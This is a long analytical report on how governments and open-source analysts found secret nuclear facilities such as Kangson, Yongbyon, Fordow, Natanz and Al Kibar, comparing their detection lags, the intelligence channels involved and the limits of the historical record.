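The name Kangsong was little help at first because it is common in North Korea, and none of the Kangsongs on the team's map fitted, according to the institute's Gudbergsdottir. At the end of June, press reports gave the name American intelligence used, Kangson, without the final "g". This is an old name, from the period of Japanese rule, for the steel town of Chollima near Pyongyang.

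The team then searched the town by process of elimination. North Korean television often shows the country's leaders inspecting factories, so the researchers matched footage of those visits to buildings around Chollima. One large building matched none of the footage. It had a wall around it, a checkpoint on the only road in, and blocks of flats much better than the houses nearby. It also had a mural of the kind North Korea often puts up to mark a leader's visit, but state media had never shown a visit there. In eight winter satellite pictures from 2017 and 2018, snow covered the surrounding roofs but not the roof of the main hall, so something inside was giving off heat.

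Lewis told The Diplomat of the building, "We can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant." Ankit Panda, a journalist there who worked with the team, asked an American government source, who confirmed that it was the site US intelligence called Kangson. Panda published the location in July 2018. The search was clever, but it depended on a leaked name to get started and a government source to confirm the result.

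The researchers dated the building from older satellite pictures. The site was farmland in 2001. In April 2002 workers were putting up the main hall, and by January 2003 it looked complete from outside. Panda's intelligence source said that the United States noticed building work there in 2007 but did not connect the site with nuclear work until 2010. The main hall had been standing for four years by 2007, so the Americans either noticed it late or were looking at later building work. The source didn't say why they made the connection in 2010, but Hecker concluded that same year that there must be another plant.

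When the CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant, workers were putting up the hall at Kangson, but the agency doesn't seem to have known about it. Panda thought the 2002 assessment was probably based on North Korea's purchases. If Kangson was meant for enrichment from the start, the CIA was right that there was a plant, and Albright was wrong to doubt it in 2007. But he was still right that the tubes couldn't prove there was one.

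### Enrichment plant or workshop?

Heinonen didn't think that Kangson was an enrichment plant. He made his case in December 2020, in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant*, published by a website that specialises in North Korea. Many important North Korean institutions have walls and monuments, he pointed out, and officials who leak intelligence to the press may leave out how confident the analysts are. He looked instead for things that a centrifuge plant needs:

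- **Air conditioning.** Centrifuges need a carefully controlled environment. Cooling units are visible in pictures of the Yongbyon plant and of Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that Khan directed, but Heinonen could find none at Kangson.
- **A single solid floor.** Windows in the January 2003 picture suggested that the building had a heavy upper storey. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms, which he thought too heavy for an upper floor. Putting the machines underneath one would also be unusual, because an earthquake could bring it down on them.
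- **A hall of the right height.** A hall for P-2 centrifuges needs to be about six metres high. This one looked higher, as machining workshops often are.
- **Support buildings.** He saw nowhere to prepare new centrifuges, repair old ones or transfer uranium gas between cylinders.
- **Deliveries.** A plant running at full capacity should handle 40 to 60 standard gas cylinders a year. A UN panel reported in August 2020 that the governments watching the site had not noticed any cylinder transfers.

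Heinonen concluded that Kangson was probably a large machine workshop that made and tested centrifuge components. He still thought North Korea likely had an enrichment plant somewhere outside Yongbyon.

The missing cylinders were probably Heinonen's best evidence, because governments presumably had far more pictures of the site than private analysts did. But Panda had noted an opening in the side of the main hall that was apparently large enough for trucks to drive through, so North Korea might have been unloading cylinders indoors. Heinonen himself accepted that the floor was big enough for 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges.

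Most of what Lewis's team had found would fit a workshop for centrifuge parts as well as an enrichment plant. Such a workshop would also be secret and well guarded, and its machinery would keep the roof warm. Heinonen wrote that only an on-site inspection could establish what the building was for, but North Korea had not let inspectors in since 2009.

### What the state photographs showed

On 13 September 2024, North Korean state media published five photographs from a visit by Kim Jong Un to an enrichment plant and a weapons institute. They did not disclose where the centrifuges were, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Facility*.

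Analysts matched the pictures to Kangson within a day. Builders had recently added an annex there, which the IAEA said was complete on the outside by early April. One photograph showed a room whose outer walls "line up well with the new construction at Kangson", Sam Lair of the Middlebury Institute said in NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). Lewis pointed out other matching features. But an expert quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024) thought Kim had probably visited a different site.

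In January 2025 the state released pictures of Kim inside the older plant at Yongbyon too. The two sets gave outsiders far more detail than they had ever had, according to VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*. VERTIC is a London group that studies how to verify treaties. Its analysts compared the photographs with satellite images, built three-dimensional models of the halls and counted repeated reflections of light on the casings to work out how many centrifuges stood in each column, as Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet* describes. Lewis and Lair also made estimates from the photographs:

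| Hall | Year completed | Estimated centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 3,936 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,968 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 |
| Yongbyon, third hall | 2022 | 1,968 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 1,968 |

The estimate for the first Yongbyon hall is very close to the 2,000 centrifuges that Hecker's hosts had stated. The total of about 12,500 is within VERTIC's range of 10,000 to 13,000. Both groups worked from the same few pictures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be.

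By June 2025 the IAEA's Grossi was calling Kangson an enrichment plant without qualification. Heinonen now seems to have been wrong about what the building is used for, but photographs from 2024 can't show how it was used in 2003. North Korea could have used the hall as a workshop at first, or filled it with centrifuges gradually. Heinonen's own rule of thumb makes a full plant in 2003 very unlikely, whenever the hall was built.

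If Lewis and Lair's count is right, the main hall at Kangson can produce about 73 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, nearly enough for three weapons. The CIA's 2002 estimate was enough for two or more weapons a year.

### A second plant at Yongbyon

In mid-December 2024, workers at Yongbyon began digging large square holes for concrete foundations on the site of a small support compound. Six months later the new building was complete on the outside. On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's Board that it had "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives its size as about 48 by 120 metres, compared with roughly 50 by 115 for the main building at Kangson.

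Satellite images taken before the new building's roof went on also showed a floor plan like Kangson's, with a large central hall and offices along the sides and ends, according to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025). Lewis and Lair estimated that the new hall was about 95 metres long. The first two halls at the older Yongbyon plant and the original halls at Kahuta are 93 metres long. North Korea seems to have copied the layout of Khan's plant as well as his centrifuges.

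This repetition helped analysts greatly. In 2018 they had to work out whether a large guarded building in a steel town was nuclear. By 2025 they had a pattern to compare the new building with, and it was inside a known nuclear complex. A country that varied its designs would have been harder to detect this way.

CSIS still advised caution until inspectors could visit the site, noting that a suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri had turned out to be a false alarm. There was no inspection, but on 3 June 2026 Kim toured what state media called a "newly commissioned nuclear material production plant". State media again left out the location, according to Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). VERTIC matched the photographs to the new Yongbyon building that month, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

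The IAEA identified the building as an enrichment plant in a report dated 28 August, after comparing the state photographs with satellite images taken during construction. The agency said the building had centrifuge cascades on both the upper and lower floors and could hold up to 28, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Heinonen had thought an upper floor unsuitable for centrifuges, but North Korean engineers evidently solved the problem, so one of his arguments about Kangson now looks much weaker.

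Analysts use "cascade" for groups of different sizes, so the same count of 28 can imply different numbers of centrifuges. VERTIC also counted 28 cascades and put the total at about 9,184 centrifuges, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. That is 328 per cascade, close to what Hecker's hosts described in 2010. Lewis and Lair had also considered a plant with 28 cascades in 2025, but with 164 centrifuges in each, so their total was half as large.

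VERTIC estimates that the new plant would be the largest publicly known in North Korea. It could make about 160 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year when fully running, which would raise the country's total to about 375 kilograms, enough for 15 weapons by the IAEA's measure.

In its August report, the IAEA also said it had found signs that the Kangson annex started operating in January 2026. On 18 November Grossi told the Board that North Korea had been extending the original Yongbyon plant, which Hecker visited, since mid-September. The outside of the extension was complete by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

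NK Pro had reported this work in September, according to *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026). The IAEA may have seen it just as early and waited for the Board to meet before reporting it. Either way, the extension was public within weeks because people were already watching the building next to it, whereas Kangson took sixteen years to become public.

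### Is there a plant at Kusong?

The evidence for a plant at Kusong, a city in the north-west, is much weaker. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told a parliamentary committee that North Korea had enrichment plants at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. He cited the IAEA as his source, but officials seem to have corrected the attribution later, according to 38 North's *New Fabrication Buildings at Kusong Facility* (2026).

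That article found only one earlier public report linking Kusong to enrichment. In 2016 Albright wrote about claims that an underground plant for developing centrifuges had existed in the area in the 1990s and early 2000s. Government officials had suggested to him that it was probably at the Panghyon aircraft factory, part of which appears to be built into a hill. 38 North knew of no public report that such a plant had operated in the past two decades.

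Satellite pictures of Kusong show a lot of activity, most of which seems to involve aircraft. Military jets often stand inside the Panghyon complex, and North Korea tests its big drones at the nearby airfield. A large set of new halls is being built just south of the complex, but their purpose isn't yet clear. Another site in the Kusong area, Yongdok-dong, is known for testing the explosives that set off nuclear warheads, according to Daily NK (2026). This connects the area to the weapons programme but isn't evidence of centrifuges there.

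Chung may have been drawing on secret intelligence. His remark caused friction with Washington, perhaps because he had revealed something real, though the Americans might also object to an ally's minister discussing such things carelessly. Other reports also hint at an unlocated plant. Panda reported in 2018 that American military intelligence had detected a third covert enrichment site. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that Chung said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment facilities. Neither Panda nor Chung gave a location for the extra sites at the time.

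News agencies now sometimes include Kusong among North Korea's enrichment sites. AFP wrote in November 2026 that North Korea "is believed to operate" enrichment facilities there, without saying who believes it. It may have been relying on Chung. When Grossi expressed concern in September about North Korea's operating enrichment plants, he named only Kangson and Yongbyon.

Kusong may matter more to the programme's past than to its present. North Korea must have tested its first centrifuges somewhere before it built a plant, and Heinonen says the location of this early research site is still unknown. An underground workshop at Kusong in the 1990s could have been that site, and it could have closed long ago.

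## How long did each discovery take, and which channel did the work?

Foreign governments took between a few months and ten years to identify the five sites compared here, depending on the site and the start date one accepts. The sites are Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar, the plant that Hecker saw at Yongbyon in 2010, and Kangson. Governments identified three of them before the site could make bomb material. The comparison leaves out Kusong, which is less well documented and has no confirmed location or dates.

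### Dates and lags

| Site | Construction start | First suspicion | Identification by a government | Public disclosure | Start of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 | Early 1990s (programme), late 2001 (site) | Late 2001 to June 2002 | 14 August 2002 | 25 June 2003 (first centrifuge) |
| Fordow | 2002, 2006–07 or late 2007 | 2004 or 2006 (site) | 2008 to summer 2009 | 25 September 2009 | December 2011 |
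| Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2001 (programme), 2005–06 (building) | March 2007 | October 2007 to April 2008 | Never, but close by August 2007 |
| Yongbyon | April 2009 | Late 1990s to 2002 (programme) | No later than November 2010 | November 2010 | November 2010, according to the hosts |
| Kangson | 2001 to April 2002 | Late 1990s to 2002 (programme), 2007 (building) | 2010 | July 2018 | Unknown |

Many of these dates are vague, so each detection lag has to be a range. The shortest lag runs from the latest plausible start of construction to the earliest plausible identification. The longest runs from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible identification.

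The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that construction at Fordow began between 10 June 2006 and mid-June 2007. According to officials' accounts, the site was identified between January 2008 and August 2009. Detection therefore took between about seven months (mid-June 2007 to January 2008) and three years and two months (June 2006 to August 2009).

The estimated lag depends heavily on when Iran began the plant. If it began in 2002, as the archive that Israel seized suggests, the same identification dates give a lag of five to seven and a half years. If it began in the second half of 2007, as Iran told the IAEA, the lag is at most two years and could be close to zero.

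| Site | Detection lag, in years | Disclosure lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 1 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Fordow, from 2002 | 5 to 7.5 | 6.5 to 7.5 |
| Fordow, from 2006–07 | 0.5 to 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Fordow, from late 2007 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Al Kibar | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7.5 |
| Yongbyon | 1.5 at most | 1.5 |
| Kangson | 7.5 to 10 | 16 to 17.5 |

These figures are rounded to the nearest half-year. The Natanz row uses the American dates; if the Mossad found the site in 2000, the detection lag was under a year. A government may have known about the Yongbyon plant before November 2010, but nobody has published evidence of this.

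If the archive is genuine, the Fordow row that starts in 2002 measures how long Iran kept its plan secret. The row that starts in 2006–07 measures how long analysts took to find the site once Iran was building again. The later date is fairer to the analysts because work seems to have paused between 2004 and 2006, when there may have been little to see except a tunnel.

Kangson had by far the longest gap between detection by intelligence agencies and public disclosure. If Panda's intelligence source was right, the United States linked the site to nuclear work about eight years before anyone published its location. At Natanz the gap was less than a year.

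Foreign governments usually suspected a programme before construction began or at about the same time, as the first table shows. In most cases, the delay came from connecting that suspicion to a particular building and working out what was inside.

Older cases look similar. According to the National Research Council, the United States photographed Israel's Dimona site under construction in the late 1950s but did not clearly establish until the early 1960s that it held a plutonium-producing reactor.

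The Council thought this record was good, and judged in 2005 that a secret weapons programme "very likely would not escape early detection". But in 2014 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities were mostly inadequate or missing. Sanger and Broad reported this in *Pentagon Study Finds Agencies Ill Equipped to Detect Foreign Nuclear Efforts*, and gave Syria's reactor and North Korea's enrichment plant as examples.

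The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Council mainly asked whether the United States learned of weapons programmes early, and it usually did. The Board asked whether the United States could find hidden buildings, which is harder. The Council also wrote before either of the cases Sanger and Broad mention. Its entry on North Korea covers only plutonium, although the hall at Kangson had already stood for two years.

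### Did governments find each site in time?

A short lag isn't much use if the builders finish sooner. Yongbyon has one of the shortest lags in the table but one of the worst results, because North Korea took only nineteen months to fill the building with centrifuges. The first outsiders known to have seen the plant were told by their hosts that it was already enriching uranium. Syria spent more than six years building its reactor, so Israel could identify it very late and still be in time.

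The United States identified Natanz twelve to twenty months before Iran fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge in the pilot plant. The main halls were still under construction then, so the real warning time was longer.

At Fordow the margin was between 2 years 4 months and nearly 4 years. This probably overstates the intelligence services' success, because Iran announced the 2011 start date only after the plant was public and inspectors were visiting, and it might have moved faster in secret. American agencies thought enrichment could begin in 2010 at the earliest. On that schedule, governments that became sure only in the summer of 2009 might have had just a few months.

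Israel had about five months to act against the reactor at Al Kibar, from March 2007 to August, when American analysts thought it could start at any time. The fuel rods that Syria's new government has since revealed make that view more believable, though it isn't clear how many were ready in 2007.

Syria would have needed more time after start-up to produce and extract plutonium, but a bombing raid had to come before start-up to avoid the risk of contamination. A government planning to send inspectors or negotiate could have used that time.

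Kangson was probably found too late, but the evidence is thin. Nobody outside North Korea knows when the centrifuges were installed. Heinonen thought the country could have had a plant with 1,000 to 2,000 machines by 2005 at the earliest, five years before the Americans reportedly linked Kangson to enrichment. On Lewis and Lair's figures, 2,000 centrifuges of the Kangson type would make roughly 37 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, or about 185 kilograms in five years. That is enough for seven weapons by the IAEA's measure. There is no evidence that Kangson made this much, but the estimate gives an idea of what a plant could produce if it went undetected for five years.

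Finding a site in time doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. Iran went on to enrich uranium at both Natanz and Fordow. Of the three sites that governments identified early enough, only Al Kibar never operated, and that was because Israel bombed it.

### Which channel supplied each step

The case histories suggest that each channel plays a different role. Purchases and human sources give the first warning, analysts use satellite images to find the building and date it, evidence from inside reveals its purpose, and an inspection or the owner's disclosure confirms it. The next table compares this pattern with the five cases.

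| Site | Alert | Locate | Identify | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Intelligence from the 1990s, sources mostly secret | Satellite images, possibly agents | Satellite images and purchases | Iran's declaration and an IAEA visit |
| Fordow | Reasoning that Iran would want a second plant | Satellite images of missiles and digging | Intercepted messages, perhaps other inside sources | Iran's letter, then an inspection |
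| Al Kibar | North Korean contacts and purchases | A tip about the region, then satellite images | Photographs from an official's computer | Photographs matched to satellite images, with inspectors much later |
| Yongbyon | Purchases | North Korea's disclosure | North Korea's disclosure | Hecker's visit |
| Kangson | Purchases | Satellite images, after a leaked name in the public search | Not disclosed | North Korean state photographs |

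We should expect something like this because a government can watch trade records for a whole country, but it can't put an agent or an inspector in every large building. Baker compares the search for secret nuclear sites to testing a population for a disease, where doctors run a cheap, error-prone test on everyone and give the expensive, reliable one only to those who test positive.

The alert column fits reasonably well, except for Fordow. Purchases helped raise the alarm about Syria and North Korea. People also helped in Syria's case, since the Americans noticed who was meeting whom. The search for Fordow began with reasoning about what Iran would want. That reasoning depended on the discovery of Natanz, which therefore served as the alert for Fordow.

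Satellite images helped analysts locate at least three of the sites, usually after they had a hint. They knew the region for Al Kibar and had noticed the anti-aircraft battery at Fordow. These two cases fit the argument in The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* that searching a country as big as Iran by satellite is very hard without a lead. The reason the Americans looked at Natanz isn't public. The Yongbyon plant is an exception, since North Korea put it inside an existing building and then told visitors where it was.

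Satellite images are better for dating a site once analysts know where it is, and the dating has become more precise. ISIS could narrow the start of work at Fordow, near Qom, only to a period of about a year. When Iran began a new building near Natanz in 2020, researchers placed the start between 30 August and 14 September, according to Defense One (2021). They used software to count the vehicles in 84 satellite images taken over three years, and found nine times as many vehicles at the site within three months of the start. This was possible because satellites were photographing Natanz far more often than they had photographed the obscure mountain at Fordow in 2006.

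The pattern for identifying sites rests mostly on two cases. Inside evidence was decisive at Al Kibar, and intercepted messages seem to have been decisive at Fordow. Natanz is a partial exception, because American analysts reportedly relied on images and purchase records. An agent may also have helped there, but no American account mentions one. Nobody has disclosed what convinced the Americans about Kangson in 2010.

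Confirmation fits the pattern best, and it depended heavily on the owner. Iran let inspectors into both of its plants, and North Korea invited Hecker and later published the photographs of Kangson. Al Kibar is the only site where outsiders made a convincing public case against the owner's wishes.

An owner's disclosure can also be selective. A speaker on *The Iran Breakdown* (2025), a programme from the Washington think tank FDD, said that after Natanz was exposed, Iran's approach was to admit 90 percent and hide the other 10. Fordow was in the hidden part. So Iran's declaration in 2003 confirmed that Natanz was an enrichment plant, but was not evidence that it was the only one.

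Inspectors don't appear in the first three columns. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared, and found that the agency's routine procedures had not started any of the investigations. Tips from intelligence services prompted those in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while in Iraq the agency was using special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Kemp, who made the estimate about the cafeteria-sized plant, told MIT News that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme came from traditional intelligence rather than IAEA inspections. Both judgements are about finding sites, but inspectors matter more once a site is known, as they did at Kalaye.

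The pattern fits Al Kibar well, Fordow fairly well, and the other three only partly. It is a reasonable guide to what each channel is good for, but a searcher can't count on the channels contributing in that order.

### What five cases cannot show

Governments identified three of the five sites in time, but five sites are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample of all secret nuclear plants, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They are not a random sample, because the table can include only sites that have been found.

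The five cases also aren't independent. The same North Korean purchases raised the alert for both Yongbyon and Kangson, and the exposure of Natanz led governments to look for Fordow. An average lag would mean very little, because one site in North Korea would raise it by years.

The tools also changed between cases. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection improves in bursts, usually after a crisis exposes a weakness. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network led governments to combine trade, shipping and network data. A lag that began in 2001 is therefore a poor guide to how long the same search would take now.

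Even specialists have to guess at the underlying numbers. Allison and Herzog built a model that scores the world's ability to detect a secret programme and a state's ability to hide one. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20, based on a general view among experts that detectors are ahead rather than on any measurement. They present the model as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast.

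The cases also can't show how much any single channel contributed, because the intelligence services used several at once. At Al Kibar, the CIA relied on both satellite images and photographs taken inside the site, and there is no otherwise identical case in which analysts lacked one of them.

Public accounts, and therefore the channel table, probably give satellite images too much credit and informants and intercepts too little, because governments can discuss images more safely. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) calls intelligence sharing critical to verification but warns that it creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors. Exile groups' accounts have the opposite bias, because the groups want credit for their informants.

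Some channels may be missing from the table. A leaked US National Security Agency memo, published by The Intercept as *Nuclear Sleuthing*, describes software that searched the agency's intercepts for the acoustic signature of centrifuges. The software had found no convincing evidence when the memo was written, but no public account of Natanz, Fordow or Kangson mentions this kind of search at all. Koopmanschap and Barten had the same difficulty when they estimated how large a data centre a country could hide, because the answer depends partly on what intelligence agencies can do by combining methods, and there is little public information about that.

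## Are these four cases typical, or were other sites missed?

The known cases probably make secret sites look easier to find than they are. Other governments missed some sites for years and learned of Iraq's main enrichment effort only after defeating Iraq in a war. Nobody knows how many sites remain hidden, though there are reasons to think the number is small.

### Why the known cases look quick

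The detection lags for Natanz, Fordow and the rest come only from sites that somebody eventually found. The sites that stay hidden longest are the most likely to be missing from this sample, and this selection bias makes the average known lag too short.

For example, suppose that countries began ten secret plants in 2010. By 2026, other governments have found six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years, so the average lag for the known plants is four years. The other four have stayed secret for 16 years. If governments found them all tomorrow, the average would rise to nearly nine years, even though the searchers had become no worse at finding plants.

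In 2017, the longest disclosure lag among the public cases was about seven and a half years. Panda published Kangson's location in 2018, which raised the maximum to at least 16 years.

### Sites that came to light late, or by another route

Iraq is the clearest case of a big programme that outsiders missed. In the 1980s it worked on electromagnetic enrichment, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had used the method for its wartime bomb and then dropped it because it needed so much equipment and electricity.

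Baker writes that Iraq's secret programme came to light only through the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had nearly succeeded in making a weapon, and had done the secret work in buildings next to ones it had declared to the IAEA. If Iraq hadn't invaded Kuwait, the programme would have stayed hidden longer, though nobody knows how much longer. This delay is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's favourable verdict on American intelligence, unless analysts get credit for a discovery that depended on a war.

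Libya's centrifuge programme was discovered through its supplier, the Khan network. *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, by Bowen, Dover and Goodman, describes how American and British intelligence learned about the network's dealings. This led to the seizure in October 2003 of the BBC China, a ship taking centrifuge equipment to Libya. That December Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme, a decision that the two countries' intelligence had helped speed up.

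Evidence about its supplier exposed Libya's programme, so nobody had to identify a suspicious building first. But IAEA inspectors had missed the programme even though Libya was under safeguards at the time. Israel had missed it too, and its surprise prompted the search that led to the discovery of Syria's reactor.

Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had no duty under it to report their plants at Dimona and Kahuta. Both cases are still useful because analysts misjudged programmes they already knew something about.

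The United States had photographed Dimona during construction. In January 1961 an American intelligence committee completed a post-mortem on why the United States had not detected Israel's programme in time. It recommended collecting more intelligence, sharing more of it between agencies, and reporting more fully on what foreign politicians wanted. Three years later, according to the Wilson Center's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, American analysts correctly thought India was likely to build a bomb. They knew about Dimona by then, but wrongly judged that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build one.

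American and British intelligence underestimated Pakistan's progress even though they were watching Khan, Kahuta's director, who had started out as an importer of equipment. The nuclear-security researcher Alexander Bollfrass makes this point in an article for Good Authority, a political-science website.

### Alarms about sites that did not exist

Analysts have also suspected nuclear sites where there were none. In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let an American team inspect the site in 1999, and the team found the tunnels empty.

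The visit established what was in the tunnels in 1999, but not what North Korea had meant to put there. Someone who entered the tunnels at Fordow early enough would have found no centrifuges either.

The worst known false alarm was about Iraq. In 2002 and 2003 American and British intelligence overestimated Iraq's nuclear and other weapons programmes, and their governments went to war with the stated aim of disarming the country. The worst known miss had also been in Iraq, about twelve years earlier. That miss may have contributed to the false alarm by making analysts anxious not to miss another secret programme.

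### Which mistake is more common?

Bollfrass tried to count the mistakes that intelligence agencies made about other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He spent several years searching government archives and asking officials to declassify files, then compared how accurately American, British, West German and East German intelligence had tracked those programmes.

Bollfrass calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of the continental European services were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He treated the exaggerations about Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

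The ten-to-one ratio of underestimates to overestimates covers only mistakes, which the two best services rarely made. If the ratio held for those two services alone, 100 of their estimates would contain fewer than ten errors, nearly all of them underestimates. Their high success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because most countries aren't building a bomb and an analyst can often be right by saying so.

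Selection bias affects this count too. A researcher can mark an estimate as too low only after the programme becomes known. If an analyst wrote in 1975 that a country had no secret plant, but the country had one that nobody has ever found, the estimate still counts as correct. The true share of underestimates could therefore be higher.

Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and that those that produced nuclear energy were more likely to mislead analysts. Collecting more information did not seem to solve the problem. One possible reason is that a big civilian industry offers an innocent explanation for almost any building or purchase. These findings are about how accurately analysts judged a programme, and they don't show that a large building is harder to spot.

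Estimates were also worse for countries that imported a lot of their equipment. Bollfrass calls this counterintuitive, since foreign purchases should be easier to track than domestic work. But analysts later had the same trouble with North Korea's aluminium tubes.

Stricter IAEA inspections, however, tended to coincide with better intelligence. Bollfrass argues that the presence of inspectors makes secret work much harder to hide, even if they check only the accounts of declared plants. So inspectors may help more than Baker's case histories suggest.

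Better sources don't guarantee better judgement either. According to the Belfer Center's *Blinded by Belief*, a summary of a talk by Bollfrass, East Germany's secret police were very successful at collecting intelligence on West Germany, but their analysts had to fit it to the official ideology and ended up with a distorted picture of West German nuclear ambitions. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, also found that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make the assessments more accurate.

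Another count gives a less lopsided result. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, tested close to 200 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. A judgement counted as correct if it gave something better than even odds and it happened, or worse than even odds and it didn't. Nearly 80 percent were correct. The percentages in the online appendix imply these numbers of errors:

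| Years | Judgements tested | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 8 | 13 |

In the 1950s American analysts repeatedly suspected countries such as Canada, Italy and Japan of wanting the bomb. Their judgements then became much more accurate, which Miller attributes to learning from their early failures. The new Corona spy satellites don't seem to explain the improvement, since they concentrated on other countries. They did target Israel, but American judgements about Israel became less accurate.

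From 1960 onwards, misses also outnumbered false alarms in Miller's data, but by less than two to one. Miller looked at what countries intended, while Bollfrass looked at their progress, over a longer period and using four countries' files. The finding that misses were more common than false alarms seems fairly well supported for nuclear programmes after 1960. The factor of ten comes from one researcher's count, and it would be unwise to apply it to other kinds of factory.

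Security officials do not underestimate everything. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed about 60,000 of their judgements and found that the officials were especially prone to false positives, though the questions were not about nuclear sites.

Historians who study individual cases tend to be harsher than either Bollfrass or Miller. Bowen and colleagues summarise three studies covering Khan, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel and North Korea. Together, the studies suggest that US predictions of when a country might develop a nuclear capability were wrong more often than right. But these cases are among the hardest and most famous. Bollfrass complains that people judge intelligence agencies by their big failures, and a list like this one leaves out the routine estimates that turned out to be right.

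### What a record with no known failures is worth

Baker found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied. That sounds like good news for inspectors, since ordinary safeguards alone had missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

But Baker calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. He knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying it. The closest case is Iran, where inspectors used their wider powers to sample three suspected sites. All three sites had uranium particles of human origin, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a success, but it isn't clear how long after the activity the inspectors found the particles.

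One success is very little evidence. Even three out of three would be weak evidence, because a system that missed 40 percent of cheats would have a better than one-in-five chance of catching all three.

The lack of attempts could mean that the protocol deters states from cheating, or that states planning to cheat avoid it, since accepting it is voluntary. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states under the protocol.

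Baker gives two reasons to think that few big secrets remain. First, a state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Second, new leaders or changed incentives lead states to reveal old programmes, as happened to varying degrees in Brazil, Yugoslavia and South Africa.

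The first reason applies much better to finished weapons than to factories, which a state has good reason to hide until the weapons are ready. The second reason is stronger, but disclosure can take a long time. Syria's new government disclosed its store of nuclear material in 2026, almost nineteen years after Israel bombed the reactor.

### What is still unexplained in Iran

The IAEA has still not located the enrichment plant at Isfahan, seventeen months after Iran declared it. In November 2026 the agency told member states it was "increasingly concerned", Reuters reported. Iran had not let inspectors see the plant or its design plans. Some diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was a target of the 2025 bombing, but a senior diplomat said its location and status were unknown.

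Those tunnels probably also hold much of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to observers cited by Cook (2026) in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*. United Nations experts estimate that Iran has more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so even a small plant could enrich it the rest of the way.

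Although the IAEA doesn't know where the plant is, intelligence services may have found it and said nothing, as they did for a time with Fordow.

Iran is also digging into a mountain near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both the Isfahan nuclear site and Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security dated the first land clearing to December 2025 and saw excavation by April. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) reports that by November there were signs of a fence that could enclose about 12,000 acres (nearly 50 square kilometres).

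Sam Lair, who also studied the North Korean plants, followed the work in daily satellite pictures. In *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (UGF means underground facility), Lair (2026) expects five tunnel entrances. The builders first tried the western side of the mountain and gave up after a few months. The rubble there is red rather than grey and gold, so he suspects they hit unsuitable rock.

Lair thinks the site is a missile base, but says he needs to see permanent buildings above ground to be more confident. The Institute also thinks missiles are possible, but says the pictures don't establish the site's purpose or confirm a link to the nuclear programme.

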